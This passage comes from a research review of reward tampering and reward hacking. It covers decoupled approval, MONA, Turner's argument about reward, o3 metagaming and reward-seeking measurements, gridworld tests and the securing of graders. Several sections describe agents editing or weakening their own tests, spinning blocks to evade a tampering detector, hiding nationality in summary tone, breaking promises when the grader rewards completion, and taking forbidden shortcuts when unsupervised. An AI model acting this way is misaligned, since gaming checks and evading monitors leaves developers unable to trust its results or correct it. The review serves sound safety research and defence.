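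Uesato and colleagues call these actions *self-aggrandizing* and admit that their assumption of equal corruption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect but don't prove that decoupled approval would still work if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough. For a coding agent, rewriting the test script to pass every program would be fairly harmless under decoupling, because all queries would get the same score and any scores from the original script would still favor good programs. Rewriting it to pass only programs that contain the same rewrite would be self-aggrandizing.

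### Apples, blocks and a locked door

The main experiment used REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents each score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next score, while moving the other corrupts every score that follows.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

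Approval came from a network rather than from people. The researchers had trained this network beforehand on a version of the task with a secure reward. They did not design it to penalize tampering, because a real supervisor may not recognize every form of it.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
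| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

These are averages over two training runs, with 5,000 evaluation episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for most agents, but by 20% for standard reinforcement learning, so the difference between 78% and 84% is probably due to chance. The agent with a secure reward could not increase its reward by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the secure-reward agent.

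Tampering fell from 78% to 18% without decoupling, and to 6% with it. The shorter time horizon may not explain all of the first drop, because the approval agents also learned from a network that had already solved the task with true rewards. The second drop is better evidence that decoupling helps, because both agents were myopic and had the same source of approval.

The agents' behavior also suggests why decoupling helped. The myopic agent without decoupling collected apples as intended until it came across one of the blocks, then threw the block to get a high score and went back to collecting apples. It tampered when it had the opportunity but didn't seek opportunities out, so the benefit of decoupling will depend on how often they arise during the task.

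Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the approval network had learned to penalize tampering. All approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. Decoupling mattered much more in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where corruption was larger than the true reward. The decoupled agent got at least 80% of its approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

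### A detector that looked accurate

A more obvious remedy is to detect and penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering, using labeled examples from agents that did and didn't tamper. They reduced the standard agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%.

In checks, the detector caught every episode in which a standard agent it had not seen before tampered. It never cut short an episode by the secure-reward agent, and adding the penalty to that agent's training reduced its tampering from 6% to 2%.

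An agent trained against the detector still learned to tamper, but took longer. Standard agents moved one block to the position they were targeting. This agent spun between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The earlier check measured how well the detector recognized tampering by standard agents, but training against the detector produced a different kind of tampering. A developer who relied on the detector might see fewer alarms and conclude that the penalty had worked. The detector might be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a finished agent than as a training penalty, although an agent that has learned to evade it could also pass that check. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with decoupled approval, so that training doesn't reward the tampering that the detector misses.

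### Approving a plan one step at a time

Some cheating is hard to spot because it is spread over several steps that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking* if at least two of the steps are needed for the high score. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), is meant to prevent such hacking even when nobody can detect it.

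In state $s_i$, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes its present reward plus the rewards it expects later:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's judgment:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea.

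Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that an ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the current state and the two current rewards. The MONA agent may therefore still have reason to mislead the overseer about its current step, and MONA does not use decoupling to prevent this.

The researchers built three environments in which ordinary training would lead to multi-step hacking. In each, they gave both methods the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

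The first environment was a programming task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. The model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. This is close to tampering, because the model wrote part of its own grader and could weaken it.

After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that consistently wrote tests it could pass without solving the task. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it chose tests that it could pass by always returning the same constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a function that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA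 agents scored lower than the ordinary agents on their own tests and higher on a separate set of good tests.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

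The agent given ordinary training scored above that limit because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but it may have had little effect on what the ordinary agent learned. Accidentally reversing the penalty in one experiment, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, hardly changed the results. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention it. The experiment is still good evidence that training can create a hidden channel between two steps and that MONA can prevent this.

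The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple example of sensor tampering. An agent in a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's released data that ordinary training of a neural network ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behavior, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behavior.

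Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because an agent that didn't start out blocking the camera might look safe only because it had never discovered the trick.

The method depends on the overseer not using actual outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers also tested approval based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and nationality affected decisions again. In the extreme case, an overseer who waited for the final result and passed the reward back to each step would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

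These experiments are fairly small. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to bring out the problem. They also built an auction environment, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this but never settled into it, so there was no stable hacking for MONA to prevent.

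### What MONA gives up

The MONA agents earned less measured reward than the agents they were compared with, but in the language-model tasks much of the difference came from the other agents' cheating. A more serious drawback is that MONA agents may fail to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took it for a mistake and later saw how good it was. An overseer who approved only of moves that made sense in advance would probably have discouraged it. None of the three environments contained a good strategy of this kind, so the experiments don't measure how much capability MONA agents would lose on tasks where such strategies matter most.

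In theory, a MONA agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the future reward the expert would collect after it. If the approval instead equals what the best possible policy would collect, the agent will find that policy. Both results assume perfect optimization, and the second also assumes an overseer who already knows how much reward the best policy would collect from every situation.

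Developers can also compromise by letting rewards count for a few steps and leaving the rest to the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for poor approval but also made hacking more likely. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did serious harm. They advised more monitoring first. Cheating has since become a routine problem. In September 2026, Rogero reported that agents sometimes violate explicit instructions by cheating, even when they mention those instructions in their written reasoning.

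MONA would help with some of this. If each command counts as a step, an agent that edits a test script gets no credit for the tests that pass later, and the overseer can disapprove of the edit itself. But an agent can write a table of expected answers in a single step, and MONA does not protect against that. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks but require more approvals. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate.

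As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of MONA at scale or reported using it to train a deployed agent. Companies train chatbots on ratings of single replies, which is similarly myopic but doesn't test MONA on long tasks.

The most notable follow-up is a pilot study by Heath, which replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from simple classifiers trained to predict intended behavior and hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to hack, so the result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring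 the hacking back.

### Where approval would come from

Heath's pilot raises a practical problem for both methods, that of getting accurate, affordable approval. The proofs of Uesato and colleagues assume a supervisor who knows the environment well enough that choosing the most approved action at each step gives the best long-term result. They met this assumption in their experiments by taking approval from a network with access to the true rewards. A developer with such a network for a real task could probably deploy it instead of using it to train another agent.

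MONA's results are more encouraging here, because the approval in its language-model tasks was crude. The judge of the tests ignored coverage, and the loan monitor checked only for nationality. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random noise to the approval and could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. But random noise is easier to handle than consistent error, since an agent can learn to exploit an overseer who is always wrong in the same way.

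The other difficulty is the amount of feedback required. The agents in Unlock Door trained for roughly 100 million steps, with a query at each one. A person who needed one second per query would take over three years without a break. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval methods that needed far less, with agents learning an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback. But decoupling makes each judgment harder, because the supervisor has to imagine the result of an action that the agent may not have taken. Using a language model as the overseer would take much less human time, if the model's judgment is good enough.

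### From an objective to a learning algorithm

The designs of Everitt and colleagues, including current-reward-function optimization, specify what an agent should maximize. Uesato and colleagues instead analyze how a learning algorithm's updates change the policy. They ask whether the expected update raises true approval and whether the policy eventually reaches the best available one. The answers can differ from what one would expect from the objective, as they found when they applied decoupling to Q-learning.

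Q-learning usually chooses the action with the highest estimated score. In the example with working and tampering, the extra 10 points don't depend on the query, so the expected score at any given moment is higher for working than for tampering. Yet a simple decoupled version of Q-learning usually ends up tampering.

While the agent mostly tampers, most scores include the extra points, and its estimate for tampering approaches 10. It occasionally queries the score for working, receives about 11, and raises its estimate for working slightly. Eventually the estimate for working exceeds the one for tampering, and the agent switches to working. The extra points then disappear, the next queries about working return 1, and the estimate for working drops. The estimate for tampering remains high because the agent has rarely queried tampering since the switch, so the agent goes back to tampering.

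The action and the query are independent at each step, but the same changing policy produces both, so over the whole of training the agent asks about tampering mostly when it is also tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making updates larger for queries that the policy rarely samples. In 98 of 100 runs with the correction, the estimates favored working more than 80% of the time. Without it, this happened in 15 runs. The supervisor's scores followed the same rule in both cases, so analyzing the feedback alone would not have revealed the problem.

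The correction also reduced tampering in Unlock Door, from 19% to 12%, but that is still twice the secure-reward agent's rate. One possible reason is that the proof covers a table with a separate entry for each action, while in a neural network an update to one estimate also changes others. The policy-gradient proof is similarly limited, because it shows that the expected update is correct but not that a large network will reach the best policy. Modern training systems also have features, such as several objectives or extra weight on certain past experiences, that could each change what the algorithm in effect optimizes.

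MONA raises the same issue when its horizon is longer than one step. Rewards beyond the horizon are not supposed to affect an action, but they help train the policy that will choose the next few actions, and those actions affect the rewards within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than ordinary long-term optimization, but say its effects are hard to predict.

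Even if the analysis of a learning algorithm is correct, the trained model may behave unexpectedly in new situations. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking, but a model may still act on goals or habits from earlier training. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn to tamper despite good checks during training. They evaluated their agents in the same kind of simulated world used for training. Farquhar and colleagues used programming problems that the model hadn't seen, but kept the same two-step routine. Neither team tested whether an agent trained by its method would avoid tampering with the reward process in an unfamiliar environment.

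## Why attention moved to training environments after 2021

In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that good software design, such as avoiding buffer overflows (a common programming error), might be enough to deal with tampering. They worried more about reward gaming, which they said might be the greatest weakness of training on a learned reward model. At the time, most reinforcement learning research took place in games and simulators, where researchers could restart the program if an agent did something disastrous.

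Everitt and colleagues asked what would happen once agents became too capable for such precautions. Before agents reached that point, developers began building a different kind that fit the theory less well. These agents often had no defenses to overcome, because the tests that scored them were files in their own working directories.

### From planning agents to pretrained models

Everitt's publications show the change beginning. In March 2021, Everitt co-wrote *Alignment of Language Agents*, which came out the same year as the reward-tampering paper. It considers what could go wrong with AI systems that only communicate with people rather than act for them, mainly deception, manipulation and harmful content. It notes that there was already plenty of evidence that systems that act game their objectives, but that researchers were only beginning to see this in language systems. It gives the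 "impressive results in generative language modeling" as one reason to study language agents.

Several of Everitt's co-authors also moved to other subjects. In 2022 Kumar worked on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. By 2025 Krakovna was testing frontier models for stealth and awareness of their situation, and Uesato was studying how cheating learned in training spreads to other behavior. Hutter continued with agent theory, including work with Cohen on the magic-box argument. Apart from the remark about language modeling, these researchers don't seem to have published reasons for changing subjects.

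The way developers built agents did visibly change. The agents Everitt and colleagues analyzed predict where each plan would lead and apply a reward function to the result. A large language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no reward function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its parameters using scores from a grader that runs outside the model, often after the attempt is over. The model doesn't compute $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ when it chooses an action, so a developer can't make it safe by replacing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$.

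At first, developers mainly used reinforcement learning to make chatbots' replies more appealing to human raters. From late 2024, companies released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, that they had trained extensively on problems a program could grade. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, has the model attempt the same problem $n$ times and weights each attempt by how its reward compares with the others:

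$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard programming problem. Three honest attempts fail and score 0, and the fourth edits the tests and scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the cheating attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each honest attempt gets about −0.6. The update makes cheating more likely and the honest approaches less likely. If the honest attempts had also passed, all four weights would be zero. This algorithm therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve, which developers need because the model has the most to learn from them.

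Reward tampering had become a practical problem by June 2025, when METR reported examples of o3 tampering with its graders. Asking a model not to cheat did not reliably stop it. Rogero gives figures for a model that hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may not mean much, but the instruction clearly didn't help.

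These developments made training environments an obvious place to intervene, since developers could see which file the model had edited and move that file. The developments didn't refute the theory of Everitt and colleagues, which concerns agents that maximize reward. Researchers had disagreed since 2022 about whether that theory describes trained networks at all.

### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning will end up pursuing reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward, and argues that training will not generally produce one. A later note limits the discussion to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

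The first premise is that, in a policy-gradient method, a reward sets the size and direction of a change to the network's parameters. The network doesn't have to receive, predict or represent the reward. The word "reward" suggests something the agent enjoys, so Turner proposes "cognition-updater" as a more accurate name.

A reward update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements at that moment, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because its training has not taught it to act for the sake of updates.

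One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but most people care about other things.

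Cohen and colleagues begin with the same ambiguity but reach the opposite conclusion. The agent in their magic-box example already plans to get as much reward as possible, so it experiments to find out what determines its reward. Turner's robot has no reason to experiment because it doesn't plan to maximize reward.

Turner then discusses proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward if the agent tries every action often enough. A person who learned this way would eventually travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug. Real agents don't explore like this, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore don't show that a real agent will discover tampering, let alone settle on it.

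Finally, an agent that understands its own training has a reason to avoid the button. If it cares about putting trash away, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about something else, and that less trash would then get put away. Everitt and colleagues' change-considering agent avoids correction for the same reason. In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Such an AI would be interfering with the reward process even though it doesn't care about reward.

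Turner concludes that AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer, has no practical relevance to alignment, and that researchers should ask what kinds of thinking their rewards reinforce instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. Turner acknowledges some uncertainty, noting that some people do seem to value reward for its own sake and that training on a wide range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward. Turner had also not yet analyzed what happens when the network starts as a pretrained language model.

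### Tampering without wanting reward

Critics accepted much of this but denied that it made tampering unlikely. A policy can pursue an outcome that tampering produces, such as a large number at a particular memory address or a test script that prints "passed". Reinforcement learning will favor such a policy if it finds one, whether or not the policy has any concept of reward. How likely this is depends on how thoroughly the algorithm searches, how easy tampering is, and which policies the network learns most readily.

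Turner's own premises support this reply. If a robot happens to press the button early in training, the update will make it press the button more often. Turner, a critic of reward-maximizer theory, considers this case and recommends keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do. In a coding environment, that means keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, which is also what the people securing training environments advise.

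Another reply is that Turner is right about selection but the example is questionable. A policy that pursues the goal scores as well as one that pursues reward only if the same actions serve both throughout training. When a grader has flaws, a policy that works out what the grader will accept scores higher than one that just tries to do the task. Checking what will be graded is also one of the few habits that help in almost every task when training covers thousands of tasks with different goals. And developers want systems that score well, so if their algorithm fails to find high-scoring policies, they replace it with one that does.

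Pretraining also weakens the argument. The robot is unlikely to think about reward early in training because it first has to learn what reward is, but a language model has read about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before its first training task. It can therefore think about them in its early attempts, and those thoughts can help it succeed. Turner has since withdrawn the part of the argument that depended on reward being unfamiliar, but still expects that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimizer. On this view, a model that hard-codes test answers is trying to pass the tests and need not care about the reward for passing them.

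### Reasoning about graders in o3

The dispute is partly empirical, and OpenAI can help study it using copies of o3 saved at different points in training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, before it had any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes, such as a hidden test or a monitor.

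Metagaming became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment environments. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one test reasoning length stayed about the same while metagaming rose steadily.

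Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments throughout this period, so the model probably didn't learn to think about graders mainly by being rewarded for cheating. Thinking about graders may have helped it earn reward honestly, for example by leading it to check cases a hidden test might cover.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The fall in the first test is hard to interpret because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes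 a simple follow-up test in which the finished o3 scored lower than two earlier checkpoints, probably because of the safety training in between.

None of this shows that o3 was pursuing reward. In the online discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one critic questions whether metagaming is a meaningful category, since any capable model will consider what sort of process produced the text in front of it. Even a model that only wanted to help the user might think about hidden tests. To distinguish such a model from one that pursues reward, researchers need to know whether the model would act differently if it believed the grader rewarded something else.

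### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested directly for *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treat the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize the test. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behavior to copy.

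A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while the developer $D$ prefers the alternative, and another copy to believe the reverse. Where $R$ is how often the model's code has the feature, they measured

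$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The features were matters of taste in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The experiments set the grader against the developer, represented by OpenAI's leadership, and also against users and a fictional European law. A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The main comparisons used log-odds because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to move.

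They first checked the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please a particular authority. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers think this training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

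They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more strongly with the grader as training went on, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less consistent in the other two.

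The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a coding task that required it. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set indicated that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
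|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 90% of attempts before reading any documents, so reading them mainly made it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Telling it that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty had little effect. The checkpoints differed similarly in a second test, on falsifying reports.

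The researchers also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to tamper with their reward by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average difference in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to tamper. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the difference rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, which has nothing to do with quotation marks or loops. The models had therefore learned more than how to edit tests, although the effect in Kimi was modest.

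This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its grader, but the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and the method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose.

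Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals related to the grader. Suppressing these signals changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned in training. Turner was right that a policy doesn't have to represent its reward process, but this model apparently did represent it and used that representation.

### Language models in the old gridworlds

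In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* returned to environments that researchers had used before the shift, converting nine of the AI Safety Gridworlds to text. These small puzzles, which Leike, Everitt and others published in 2017, have an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designer intended. Çağatan and Zhao told each model which actions were available but not what the goal was.

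Only one of these puzzles, Tomato Watering, tests tampering. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which suggests it used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. Since the prompt didn't mention tomatoes or watering, a model could have used the bucket without intending to deceive anyone.

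Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models with GRPO on four of the puzzles, excluding Tomato Watering. Before training, the models had low observed rewards and low hidden scores. After training, the observed reward was well above the hidden score in both puzzles where the two could differ. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25, because it took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In Boat Race, models moved back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps, and got an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

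The paper attributes this to poor exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding trick immediately, and GRPO reinforced it before they had tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and more detailed credit for each step didn't solve the problem.

That explanation fits Turner's view that an agent learns from what it happens to try. But the scores suggest that the rewards also contributed to the failures. In tests without training, a larger Qwen model that completed laps in Boat Race got an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained models got by going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is away, so an agent that explored perfectly would still take it. Both Turner's account and the theory of reward maximizers predict these failures, and the study's results can't show which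 is right.

One result shows the risk of judging designs by behavior alone. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it didn't avoid the tile that could shut it down. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and an agent that understood the tile might have avoided it.

### What this means for agent theory

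Turner's account of the training update has held up. The definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that a trained network maximizes reward, and the early o3 checkpoint, though trained with rewards, responded only weakly to what it believed the grader wanted. Anyone who applies a theorem about reward maximizers to a language model therefore has to show that the model behaves enough like a reward maximizer.

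The forecast that thoughts about reward would stay secondary looks much weaker, because the late o3 checkpoint followed the grader over its developer even on whether to keep a promise. This does not make it a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, since a model can follow its grader without preferring the reward signal to a finished task. But it undermines the advice to stop worrying about objectives, because the more closely a model follows its grader, the more it matters what the grader rewards.

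The evidence makes agent theory's diagnosis more relevant than many of its proposed remedies. A model that knows about its grader and acts to satisfy it has some of the instrumental goals that Everitt and colleagues describe, and researchers can use their diagrams to see where those goals would lead. But current-reward-function optimization requires replacing the reward function the model plans with, and nobody can do that in a network that learned this behavior during training. Decoupled approval and MONA avoid this obstacle because they change the feedback or the update, so they work on any policy trained with them.

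The other designs could become usable if developers returned to agents that plan with an explicit reward function, for instance by combining a language model with a separate planner that scores predicted outcomes. Until then, designs that change how a model learns from its grader apply most directly to language models, and they still depend on good feedback from the grader.

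## The case for securing graders and environments

The main argument for securing graders and environments is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so it does not reinforce a cheat that earns none. The argument holds whether or not trained models pursue reward, which Turner and the critics disagree about, because the training update works the same way in either case.

In the earlier example of four attempts at a hard programming problem, GRPO reinforced the fourth, which edited the tests, because the three honest ones had failed. If the official tests are on a machine that the agent can't reach, editing its own copies doesn't change the score. The fourth attempt then scores 0 like the others, all four weights are zero, and the model learns nothing from the edit. If one of the honest attempts succeeds, the attempt that edited the tests gets a weight of about −0.6,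 and such edits become less likely.

Securing the grader works even if nobody notices the agent's edit. A penalty works only if a monitor detects the cheating, and the agent that Uesato and colleagues trained against a tampering detector learned to evade it. An attempt may contain both a pointless edit and an honest solution, and the training update then reinforces both. But if the edit doesn't make success more likely, the effects of these updates on editing should cancel out over many attempts.

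When a grader accepts cheats, training can make the model worse at the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which training raises the grader's score but makes the answers less correct. In an experiment reported in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on flawed graders while an exact grader scored every attempt in the background. In every repetition, training on one overly lenient grader produced lower true reward than training on the exact grader, and most of these differences were statistically significant. The model exploited a second lenient grader of a different design even more.

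Securing the grader also works with any training algorithm, because it doesn't change the update rule. Decoupled approval needed a special correction before it worked with Q-learning. Developers can already measure the effect of securing a grader by running the same agents before and after a change and counting the cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes counting easier by building known weaknesses into its tasks, so software can flag any use of them without a person or a model judging the transcript.

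### One task from setup to score

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on how the Chinese company trained its latest language models, describes a task in which an agent has to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The library shows a misleading error message when a user removes a required column from a time series. The agent works on a copy of the project from before the developers fixed the bug, and unit tests score the result. In one run, the agent decided to download the current version of the affected file, which already contained the fix, from the project's public repository.

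Before the agent starts, the developer removes leaked solutions. Building the project with the correct fix can leave traces of it in build logs, caches or compiled files, and the project's version history may contain the fix itself. Xiaomi deletes these traces and any history after the agent's starting point, but keeps the third-party libraries that the agent needs.

Network restrictions keep the agent from finding the same fix online. Xiaomi isolates the whole container, the closed-off software environment in which the agent works. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes a more selective method for some environments, in which the software around the model checks commands before they run. When it blocks a command, it notifies the agent so that the agent can continue without that command.

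Read-only task files stop the agent from editing the tests or their settings while it works. The agent may still be able to change other things the tests rely on, such as an installed library.

When the agent finishes, the developer's software copies only the deliverable, here the corrected source file, into a separate grading environment that holds the official tests. Anything else the agent changed stays behind. Harbor, a set of tools for packaging and running agent tasks, offers this as an option. Because the grader receives only copied files, tasks whose grading depends on something else, such as a program the agent left running, need to be redesigned.

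Finally, the official tests run on the copied file. If they crash, time out or give no readable result, the score has to be 0, since otherwise the agent could gain by breaking the grader.

One gap remains in coding tasks because the grader has to run the program the agent submits. That program could interfere with the tests from inside the grading environment, so the developer also has to limit what it can access.

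### How much each measure removes

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated what each of these measures would achieve separately. The researchers selected 456 runs for human review from more than 31,000 public agent runs. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them, with 419 separate exploits. The share with reward hacking is not a typical rate of cheating, because the researchers selected the runs and included some in which agents had been prompted to cheat.

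A *package* is everything that defines one task, including its instructions, files, tests and settings. A *dimension* is one of seven conditions that must hold for the score to be trustworthy, and a package is exposed on a dimension if an agent's exploit broke that condition. Zheng and colleagues counted a measure as securing the package only if it would have made every such exploit impossible.

| Dimension | What has to be true | Exposed packages secured by a separate grading environment |
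|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see hidden tests or answers | 82–95% |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader | 82–95% |
| Handoff | Only the declared deliverable reaches the grader | 82–95% |
| Reward source | The score comes from the grader's own output | 82–95% |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and unreadable results count as failures | None |
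| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't help later attempts | Some |
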